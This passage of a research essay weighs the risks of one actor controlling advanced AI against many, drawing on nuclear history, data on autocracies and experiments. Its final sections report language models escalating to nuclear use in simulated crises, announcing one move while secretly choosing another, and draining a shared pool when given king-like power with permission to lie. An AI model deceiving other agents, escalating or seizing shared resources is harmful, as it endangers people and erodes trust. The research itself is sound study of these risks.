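The strikes removed much of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but they also ended the inspections that had shown outsiders how much it had. The dispute continued, with a second American and Israeli campaign beginning on 28 February 2026. In November, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iranian politicians were discussing whether to leave the treaty.

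An AI monopolist could face the same recurring danger of war, which would add to its residual hazard.

### The bargain in late 2026

New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial sharply critical of the American government, President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits during negotiations. The United States wants the next agreement to include China, but China refuses, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates that China has about 620 warheads.

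The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) estimates that the nine nuclear states had about 9,745 warheads available for use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

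The NPT's members meet every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure largely to a dispute over one sentence, which the United States insisted on, saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities.

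The five recognised nuclear powers cooperated at the conference only to remove specific commitments about their own weapons from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists a ban on using nuclear weapons first and a successor to New START among the items dropped. This is what one would expect of a cartel, and it shows the weakness of a bargain in which the strongest members decide when to keep their side.

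The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the three largest nuclear powers could lead to unchecked proliferation. So far, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, and no country has joined the nuclear powers since North Korea's first test in 2006. If Iran or another country acquires nuclear weapons in the next few years, the case for relying on agreements among rivals will look weaker.

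### Does each new holder add risk?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that a slow spread would make war less likely. He reasoned that a leader who misjudges a nuclear-armed enemy might lose every major city, rather than a province as in earlier wars. The possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, so even a small arsenal can keep the peace if part of it would survive a first strike. In the formula for several independent controllers, this would mean that each holder's chance p of starting a war falls as more rivals acquire the bomb.

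Scott Sagan replied that the armies that handle nuclear weapons do not behave like Waltz's cautious leaders. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), which he wrote with Waltz, Sagan argues that military officers are often inclined towards preventive war and their routines can leave weapons exposed to a surprise attack. He expected some new nuclear states to lack the strong civilian control that had restrained these tendencies in the United States.

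Sagan's other argument draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave operators little time to react. Adding safety devices does not always help, because each one makes the system more complicated and may encourage people to take more risks. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan found many dangerous incidents in the American nuclear forces, which he had expected to be among the safest.

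Waltz and Sagan could both be right, since the same weapons might make leaders more careful and accidents more destructive. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 partly supports both. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), India attacked air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, but both countries then took steps to avoid escalation.

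Statistical tests have not settled the matter. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states over more than a century. He found that two nuclear states were far less likely to fight a war with each other, but a pair with only one nuclear state was more likely to. His first result was extreme, implying that nuclear weapons made war between two nuclear states about 2.7 million times less likely.

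Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), showed that this number came from the statistical method. If a sample contains no wars between nuclear states, a standard model can produce an almost arbitrarily large estimate of the effect. Using methods designed for this problem, they found that the risk of war did not differ significantly between pairs of nuclear states and other pairs. There are too few pairs of nuclear states, and too few wars, to confirm or refute Waltz's theory.

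Research has found that pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons had more low-level conflicts, but not more wars, probably because states pursue wider interests after they get the bomb. This fits the rise in American interventions after 1990.

### False alarms and a falling bomb

On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had run a training scenario on equipment connected to the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

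On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov's report was a guess, and another officer might have guessed differently.

In the third case, which involved no enemy, an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina in January 1961 and released two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell. A safety engineer at a government weapons laboratory later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion.

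A monopoly on nuclear weapons would largely remove the danger in the first two cases, because a country with no nuclear rival has no reason to mistake a computer fault for a nuclear attack. It would not prevent bombs from falling by accident. Similarly, only some AI accidents require a rival.

*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a study by the London institute Chatham House, describes 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. Most involved American or Soviet forces, which had the most weapons and kept many of them ready to launch. American archives are also unusually open, so the smaller powers may have had incidents that outsiders never heard about. In one publicly known case, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022.

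Near accidents are concentrated in two countries, which makes it hard to say how the risk depends on the number of nuclear states. SIPRI estimates that Russia and the United States own 83% of usable warheads. If the risk is proportional to warheads, disarming the other seven nuclear states would reduce it by only 17%. If every pair of nuclear states is equally dangerous, disarming those seven would reduce it by 97%, because only one of 36 pairs would remain. The near accidents fit the first assumption better. The fighting between nuclear states fits neither, since much of it has been between India and Pakistan.

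### Estimates of the yearly risk

Martin Hellman, an engineer known for his work on cryptography, broke the risk into steps in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, or 6% a year. One of the three did lead to such a crisis. He then guessed that a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that its use had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. The yearly risk from this route is

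0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.02% to 0.5%

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) modelled the risk that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because of a false alarm. They combined the rate of past alarms with the chance that leaders would believe one. Their estimates of the annual probability range from a few hundredths of a percent to several percent.

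In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed 85 experts, whose average estimate was a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 1%.

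| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American–Russian war after a false alarm | A few hundredths of a percent to several percent |
| Lugar's experts | Any nuclear attack | 3.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | More than ten million deaths | 0.24% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | More than ten million deaths | 0.05% |

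The survey figures in the table assume a constant yearly hazard. They differ partly because they cover different events, and a single bomb in one city is much more likely than a war that kills ten million. But two groups answering the same question in 2024 differed by a factor of five. In the earlier illustrative case, a monopoly broke even over a century if the distributed hazard was 0.43% a year. Some of these estimates are above that rate and others are below it, so they could not show whether a nuclear monopoly on the same terms would have been worthwhile.

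The absence of nuclear war since the first Soviet test in 1949 does little to narrow the range of plausible yearly risks. If the risk had been 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war until now would have been 93%. At 1% a year, it would have been 46%. Only a risk above about 3.8% a year would have made avoiding one less than 5% likely.

Survivorship bias makes the evidence weaker still, because if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study the record. If 1,000 worlds had a yearly extinction risk of 1% and another 1,000 had a risk of 0.1%, about 460 of the first group and 930 of the second would still have people after 77 years, and all those people would see the same record of survival. On one view, survival is still evidence of safety, because twice as many survivors live in the safer worlds, while on another it is no evidence, because nobody could have observed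 anything else. The bias is much smaller for wars that leave survivors, which would include many nuclear wars.

Near accidents avoid part of this problem because people survive to report them. The 13 cases in the Chatham House study amount to about one every three years. If each had a 2% chance of becoming a nuclear war, the yearly risk was about 0.6% and the chance of avoiding war in all 13 was 77%. At 10% each, those figures become about 3% and 25%. Avoiding war would not be very surprising under either assumption. The same difficulty will arise with AI incidents, because a list of near accidents does not include the chance that each would have ended in catastrophe.

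### Fissile material and the inputs to AI

Restraint worked as well as it did partly because a bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amounts from which someone might be able to make one weapon. Producing them takes large, unusual plants, and inspectors can weigh the output. AI has no single input with all of these properties.

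| Input | Can a thief copy it? | What inspectors can check | How control changes with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | No | Plants, weight and enrichment | The amount needed for a bomb changes little |
| Chips | No | Number, location and perhaps use | A given capability needs fewer of them |
| Model weights | Yes, perfectly | Access to the original files | One leak can end control permanently |
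| Algorithms | Yes, as ideas | Very little | Publication and rediscovery spread them |

Chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and American export controls already rely on this. But as algorithms improve, a given capability requires fewer chips. Suppose training some dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and the number halves each year. After five years it would take about 3,100, and after ten fewer than 100. Controls that kept rivals from building the world's most powerful model could therefore fail to keep a small company or a criminal group from building a model that was dangerous a decade earlier.

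Stolen weights would be harder to contain than stolen uranium. Iran's missing uranium is a serious concern, but there is a fixed amount of it in some physical place, and whoever has it must still enrich it further and build a weapon. Someone who stole a model could make a thousand copies within a day, and algorithms spread much as the basic physics of the bomb did.

Civilian use of a technology does not always make control harder. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that nuclear power programmes give countries more of the skills they would need for a bomb, but also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more expensive. A country whose economy relied on imported chips or foreign AI services would also have a lot to lose by breaking an agreement. Detection would be less certain, because misusing an AI model may not leave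 a physical trace as distinctive as uranium enriched far beyond what most reactors need.

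## How long unchecked rulers last and how they behave

Controls on a dangerous technology leave their enforcer unrestrained. The enforcer's behaviour determines q, the chance that a monopoly becomes a permanently bad regime, and λ, the share of value that would survive under it. The closest evidence is how rulers have behaved when few people at home could stop them, and how long they kept power.

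### Mass killing

The political scientist R. J. Rummel produced the best-known count of killings by governments. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding battle deaths. He attributed 138 million of these killings to totalitarian regimes, 29 million to other autocracies and 2 million to democracies.

Historians dispute the totals. Rummel collected published estimates for each episode and chose a figure within their range, so unreliable sources could push his numbers up. Tomislav Dulić found in 2004 that this had happened with Yugoslavia. Rummel attributed almost 43 million deaths to Stalin's rule. The historian Timothy Snyder, drawing on research in the Soviet archives, estimates about 6 million deliberate killings, or 9 million deaths if foreseeable ones from hunger, deportation and the camps are included.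 Even with Snyder's higher number, totalitarian regimes account for more than three times as many deaths in Rummel's count as all other governments combined.

Death tolls also depend on whether they include famine. 80,000 Hours says a handful of twentieth-century atrocities killed tens of millions of people, perhaps over 100 million, but its list includes the Ukrainian famine and China's Great Leap Forward, in which most victims starved.

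Rummel later raised his total to 262 million, partly by attributing about 50 million deaths to European colonial rule. The colonial deaths weaken the contrast between democracies and autocracies, because some colonial powers held free elections at home while their subjects abroad could not vote them out. If a democracy held a monopoly on AI, most of humanity would be in a similar position.

Later research avoids some of these problems by studying where mass killing starts instead of adding up deaths. Barbara Harff (2003) examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. These outcomes were about three and a half times as likely in autocracies as in democracies. Kristine Eck and Lisa Hultman (2007) studied the deliberate killing of civilians in more recent wars and found that autocratic governments killed more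 than other governments did, while rebels killed more in democracies.

Most autocrats never commit murder on this scale. The Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany account for about 70% of all deaths in Rummel's original count. An average over all autocracies is therefore a poor predictor of what one unchecked ruler would do, because the typical ruler kills far fewer people than the average and the worst kill far more.

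### Famine

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He argued that newspapers and opposition parties reveal a food shortage early, and that a government that must win elections has a strong motive to respond. China had neither protection between 1958 and 1961, when local officials exaggerated the harvest and about 30 million people died in the famine.

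Critics point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments, though on a much smaller scale. Most autocracies have no famines either. Sen also stressed that democracy is much better at preventing sudden disasters than at ending ordinary hunger. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's everyday death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths every eight years outnumbered those in China's great famine.

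A democracy can fail to prevent famine in a territory that is not independent. Britain was a democracy and ruled Bengal in 1943, when up to 3 million people died in a famine there. AI could give a dominant actor better information than Mao got from his officials, but it would not give that actor a motive to help people who have no power over the government.

### Starting wars

*Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), by the political scientist Jessica Weeks, examines which autocracies start international conflicts. Weeks separates regimes where elites can punish the leader from personalist regimes, where nobody can, and civilian elites from military ones. She finds that civilian regimes with powerful elites are no more belligerent overall than democracies, while personalist rulers and military juntas start more conflicts.

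Weeks argues that personalist rulers are aggressive because no one can reliably restrain or remove a reckless one, and because the people who reach such positions tend to be more willing to use force. By contrast, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, two years after the Cuban missile crisis, and his recklessness abroad was one of their complaints.

In a junta, officers can remove the leader, but they are less sceptical of force than civilians are, so their power to remove him does less to prevent war. Military rule is also more likely to arise and persist where neighbours threaten a country's territory, which may explain part of juntas' record of conflict. A board or council that could dismiss the person in charge of an AI monopoly would be a useful check only if its members wanted to avoid conflict.

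Fear of losing power can also push rulers into war. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) reports that 69% of personalist dictators were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing office, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Other studies find that dictators who expect such punishment are more likely to start wars. A ruler whom AI made impossible to overthrow would have less reason to start a war out of this fear, but would also answer to nobody after a disastrous one.

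### How long they last

Geddes, Wright and Frantz cover 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group supplies its leaders and who influences policy, so one regime can outlast several leaders. Iran has been an autocracy throughout its modern history, but the monarchy that fell in 1979 and the clerical government that replaced it count as two regimes.

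The median regime lasted 14 years, and the median for military and personalist regimes was eight. Military regimes had about a 13% chance of ending in any given year, and monarchies about 2%. Individual leaders fell after about seven years on average.

These rates make very long rule unlikely. At a constant yearly risk of ending, a regime with a median lifespan of 14 years would have a 0.7% chance of lasting a century. A monarchy with a 2% yearly risk would have a 13% chance. Real risks change over time, and regimes that survive their early years may be sturdier than average. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 and passed it on twice.

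Autocracy often continues after a dictator falls. About 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. By one common measure, the median unbroken period of autocracy was 28 years, twice the median life of a single regime. The earlier calculation, in which bad regimes fall within a century and do no lasting damage, is therefore optimistic if it assumes that a better regime always follows. Since the Cold War, though, regime collapses have led to democracy much more often.

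### Which exits AI could close

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Nearly all these exits required other people to act against the ruler or stop obeying.

| How the dictator lost power | Share | What it usually required |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 68% | Officers or other insiders with armed support |
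| Popular uprising | 11% | Large crowds, and often soldiers who refused to fire |
| Public pressure to democratise | 10% | Protesters, and insiders willing to give way |
| Assassination | 7% | Someone able to reach the ruler |
| Foreign intervention | 5% | Another state strong enough to win |

If automated forces made coups impossible and changed nothing else, dictators would lose power in these ways about a third as often. The effect would probably be larger, because the success of an uprising also depends on soldiers and police, whom a ruler could replace with machines that follow orders. If AI eliminated nine-tenths of the yearly risk to a regime with a median lifespan of 14 years, the regime's chance of lasting a century would rise from 0.7% to 61%.

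Peaceful exits also need cooperation. Geddes and colleagues find that nearly three-quarters of regimes that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those that fell to coups, uprisings, rebels or invaders. Insiders have a reason to negotiate when they need other people's support and expect to be safe afterwards. Among leaders of party-based regimes that fell, 80% avoided exile, prison and death if democracy followed, compared with only 36% if another autocracy took over. If AI ran the country without officials, insiders would need less support from others and so have less reason to negotiate.

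Foreign intervention is rare, but it ended some of the worst regimes. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and neighbouring countries drove out Idi Amin in Uganda and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. An AI monopoly could rule out such intervention.

Death is harder for a ruler to avoid, although it often leaves the regime in place. After Islamist gunmen killed Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, who came from the same inner circle, kept the system going for almost thirty years. The people who maintain a dictator's AI systems might also become as dangerous to him as his generals once were. He would be safe from them only if the AI could maintain itself or detect their plots.

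### Democracies that lose their checks

An AI monopoly might begin in a democracy, where voters and courts could restrain its holder. Recent data give reason to worry about how long those restraints would last. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey by the research institute V-Dem, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. V-Dem classes India as an autocracy that still holds multiparty elections. If India counted as a democracy, the share would be about 56%.

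V-Dem finds that 44 countries are becoming more autocratic. Of these, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of the 28 are no longer democracies. The 28 were counted because they had already deteriorated, so their failure rate does not apply to democracies in general.

In the usual pattern, elected leaders dismantle the checks on their power one at a time. They pressure the media and civic groups, weaken courts and legislatures, and tilt elections in their favour. Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010, and V-Dem reclassified it as an autocracy only in 2018. Each step may look minor or legal, so soldiers and officials may have no obvious moment to refuse.

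The United States and China are the countries most likely to have a national AI monopoly. V-Dem places China among the most repressive autocracies. It reports that the US score on its liberal democracy index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1. The part of the index that measures how well Congress restrains the president fell to its lowest level in more than a century. The electoral part held steady, but V-Dem reassesses elections only in years when they are held, so the 2025 score reflects the 2024 vote.

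These scores rely largely on expert judgement, which the general mood may affect. Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy in the years they studied. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, thinks the decline is real. But according to Re: Russia, he has observed that it is slower than the declines of the twentieth century and usually brings less violence and less complete control.

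Some countries have also recovered. In Brazil in 2022, Poland in 2023, and Botswana and Mauritius in 2024, voters removed governments that had weakened democracy. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, and parliament voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote partly to soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly. An automated force might have cleared the parliament building before the vote.

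### What the record implies about the chance of a bad regime

None of these rulers had AI far better than everyone else's, and nearly all had foreign rivals. Without rivals, a bad regime would last longer, but it is less clear how its behaviour would change. Foreign governments can punish atrocities, but foreign threats can also provoke them or serve as an excuse for them. The past is therefore a better guide to how rulers use power than to how long a ruler with an AI monopoly could keep it.

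Many autocracies arise in poor countries or during civil wars, and both poverty and civil war make mass killing more likely under any government. A state able to monopolise AI would be rich and well organised, so it might be less prone to collapse into violence. But its wealth would not guarantee restraint. Nazi Germany was one of the most industrialised countries of its time when it carried out the Holocaust.

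q depends on the chance that the holder turns bad and the chance that a bad regime then becomes permanent. The first chance is substantial. It is highest for a single ruler whom nobody can remove, lower for a civilian leadership whose members can dismiss their leader, and probably lowest for an established democracy, at least at first. The number of democracies fell from 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025, a net loss of about 1% a year. In one earlier example, a monopoly was the better option only if its yearly chance of turning into a permanent tyranny was below about 0.8%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because many of the failed democracies were young or poor and few became anything like totalitarian. But the comparison shows that a democratic holder would have to be safer than democracies have recently been on average, or its failures would have to be reversible.

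History is much less useful for estimating the second probability. An estimate of q based on how long past rulers lasted would be far too low if AI let rulers do without other people's cooperation.

Both q and λ depend on what counts as a bad regime. If the term covers every autocracy, q is fairly high, but most people under such governments have lives well worth living, so λ is well above zero. If it covers only regimes like Stalin's or Pol Pot's, q is much lower and λ may be zero or negative. Combining the frequency of ordinary autocracy with the severity of totalitarian rule would overstate the harm of a monopoly, and the reverse would understate it.

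## Laboratory games, war games and simulated crises

Researchers cannot easily use history to separate how power affects people from what kind of people seek it. Experimenters can separate the two by assigning power at random, and they can run the same crisis many times. But their games are short, and players usually win or lose only a few dollars.

### Paying to prevent a shared disaster

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether groups would pay to avert a shared loss. In each group, six people received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each person could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing it, depending on the group.

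*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the game, reports that most of the original groups missed the target. Even at a 90% risk, only about half reached it. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups fell just short. This is the worst way to fail, because the players have contributed almost as much as a successful group.

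At a 90% risk, players who each pay a fair share keep €20, while players in a group that pays nothing keep €4 on average, so one person deciding for all six should have paid. At a 10% risk, paying nothing leaves €36 on average, so groups that let the fund fail were not necessarily making a mistake. The 90% version is the relevant one for AI because about half the groups failed to prevent a disaster that every member had good reason to prevent.

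Milinski's groups had no leader, so the game does not measure how much better a single controller would do. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, leaderless groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders ignored the messages, but cooperative players became more willing to keep paying after their group had fallen behind.

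### Sheriffs and kings

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let people choose how to punish those who did not contribute to a common project. Participants could punish one another directly or pay in advance for a third party to do it. Most chose the third party if the system also punished people who contributed to the project but did not pay for enforcement, even though the third party cost money when there was nobody to punish.

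This supports central enforcement, but the sheriff had no interests of its own and could not take the players' money. It is closer to an inspection agency that several AI powers jointly fund than to a dominant actor.

In 2011, James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker tested a more dangerous kind of authority, a "king" who could take whatever the other players left. Borah (2026) describes the experiment in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. Groups of four strangers shared $120. Three "peasants" could each take up to $30, and then the king could take everything that remained. Players received a third of whatever they took, plus an equal share of whatever the group left. If nobody took anything, each earned $30. If only the king took money, and he took all of it, he earned $40 and the others earned nothing, so he gained $10 while the peasants lost $90 between them. Borah reports that giving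 one player this power was enough to push groups towards ruining the shared fund.

A dominant actor in AI would have the power both to punish and to take. Neither experiment tested that combination, because the sheriff could only punish and the king could only take.

### Leaders with more followers and more options

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues studied whether more power makes leaders more selfish. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and could keep the default payments or change them. One option gave the leader 50 extra points but reduced the followers' payments by 60 in total. Some leaders could also choose an option that gave them 150 points and reduced the followers' payments by 180.

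Leaders with one follower and no extra option had a 39% chance of enriching themselves at the group's expense. The chance was 61% with three followers, 59% with the extra option and 78% with both.

However, leaders with more power also faced different payoffs. Bendahan and colleagues kept the followers' total loss the same, so a loss of 60 points for one follower became a loss of 20 for each of three. Some leaders may have taken more because the harm to each person was smaller. The extra option also tripled the possible gain. These differences make it harder to say that power itself changed the leaders. The result is still relevant, though, because a ruler of billions could spread losses even more thinly and gain far more.

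A second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions and gave 72 of them more power along the way. Beforehand, only 3% of participants said a responsible leader should choose the selfish option. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Selfish choices were most common among leaders with both high power and high testosterone. If this applies outside the laboratory, choosing an honest person to run an AI monopoly would be a poor substitute for limiting what that person can do.

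### Playing out the race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which four or more teams, representing governments and technology companies, compete to develop radically transformative AI. Players choose policies and research projects, some of them in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

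Companies in these games usually raced. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it themselves. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party secretly broke the agreement. Games tended to go better when players paused before anyone reached the most advanced level.

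Attempts at dominance often failed. Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, and theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Some careful safety programmes failed because a trailing state started a conflict rather than accept a rival's permanent dominance.

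Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that if one AI system is going to dominate, its owner must first guarantee other states' autonomy. Such a promise might lower the transition risk in the break-even calculation by making an attack less likely, but the researchers also ask what would stop the winner from breaking it.

The game's rules assume that more controllers are more dangerous, so its results cannot show this. Each team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any roll fails. The same small group designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote up the results, and only 17 of the 43 games have standard written records. Most games included people who worked on AI or were training to do so, and these players may have acted out what they already feared.

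Even so, real governments could make some of the same moves, such as stealing a leader's model or attacking its data centres. The games are better evidence that people will think of these moves than of how often they would make them.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Language models can play the same crisis many times at little cost. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models, now several generations old, through a simulated two-week crisis with 27 possible actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons.

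Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have also since replaced these. Each model led one of two nuclear powers. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level, counting both sides when a model played itself.

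| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice through simulated accidents, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. Both times, GPT-5.2 had already chosen a very high level of escalation. The side that suffered an accident knew what had happened, but its opponent saw only the attack.

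No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. If rival governments let models like these make their decisions, deterrence between a few AI powers would be much less reliable than between cautious human leaders.

The setting may have encouraged this behaviour. In some scenarios, a rising power was told that its opportunity might not return, and 12 of the 21 games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without one. Payne cautions that the deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so other details may explain part of the difference. The tournament also had no human players for comparison. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all the games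 were in English and investigates whether another language might make models more restrained.

### When one model can take everything

Borah adapted the experiment with kings for language models. Four copies of a model share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to the original $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. A "boss" moves last, after seeing the others' choices, but can take no more than they can. A "king" also moves last but can take everything left. In the final version, the king can lie to the others about the size of the pool.

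The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs for each entry.

| Model | Equal players | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

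Across all 11 models that Borah tested, the survival rate was 73% lower with a king than with equal players. Ignorance does not explain this, since GPT-4o-mini correctly answered every test question about how much it could safely take, yet its pools collapsed within a round or two under a king. But under the same rules, the result depended heavily on which model held power. GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash kept the pool going in every run with a king who could not lie.

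The king in Borah's experiment cannot stop the peasants from taking money, but a dominant actor in AI could by definition stop others from matching it. The experiment therefore tests the abuse of power but not the main supposed benefit of concentrating it, which is the ability to stop others.

Equality does not guarantee success either. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four models with equal roles overused a shared energy reserve and left themselves worse off. Letting models govern themselves can help. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five models managed a fishery and could propose and vote on binding rules. Self-government raised the survival rate of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few to keep everyone alive.

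### Changing the number of AI developers

No experiment seems to have compared one controller of advanced AI with several while keeping everything else the same. The closest work uses a simple race. In each round, a developer chooses Safe, which moves it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves it one and a half steps and pays more. The leader at the end wins a prize, but Unsafe choices raise the chance that the winner loses everything.

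Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play an AI race game in pairs. In the planned tests, players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of losing everything was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

In further analysis that was not planned in advance, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage risk, but this result was only just statistically significant, and one version of the analysis did not confirm it. The stronger finding suggests that one rival's recklessness can encourage another's, which would make each controller more dangerous than it would be alone. The game only partly resembles a race to dangerous AI, because a setback harms only the winner.

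Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to language models and varied the number of players.

| Model | Unsafe choices, three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Risk did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the difference between the two models was much larger than any effect of adding players. Pham and colleagues warn that adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the table does not isolate the effect of the number of players. Models may also make errors about how the game works. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, stated the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly identified how a move changed the race only 22% of the time.

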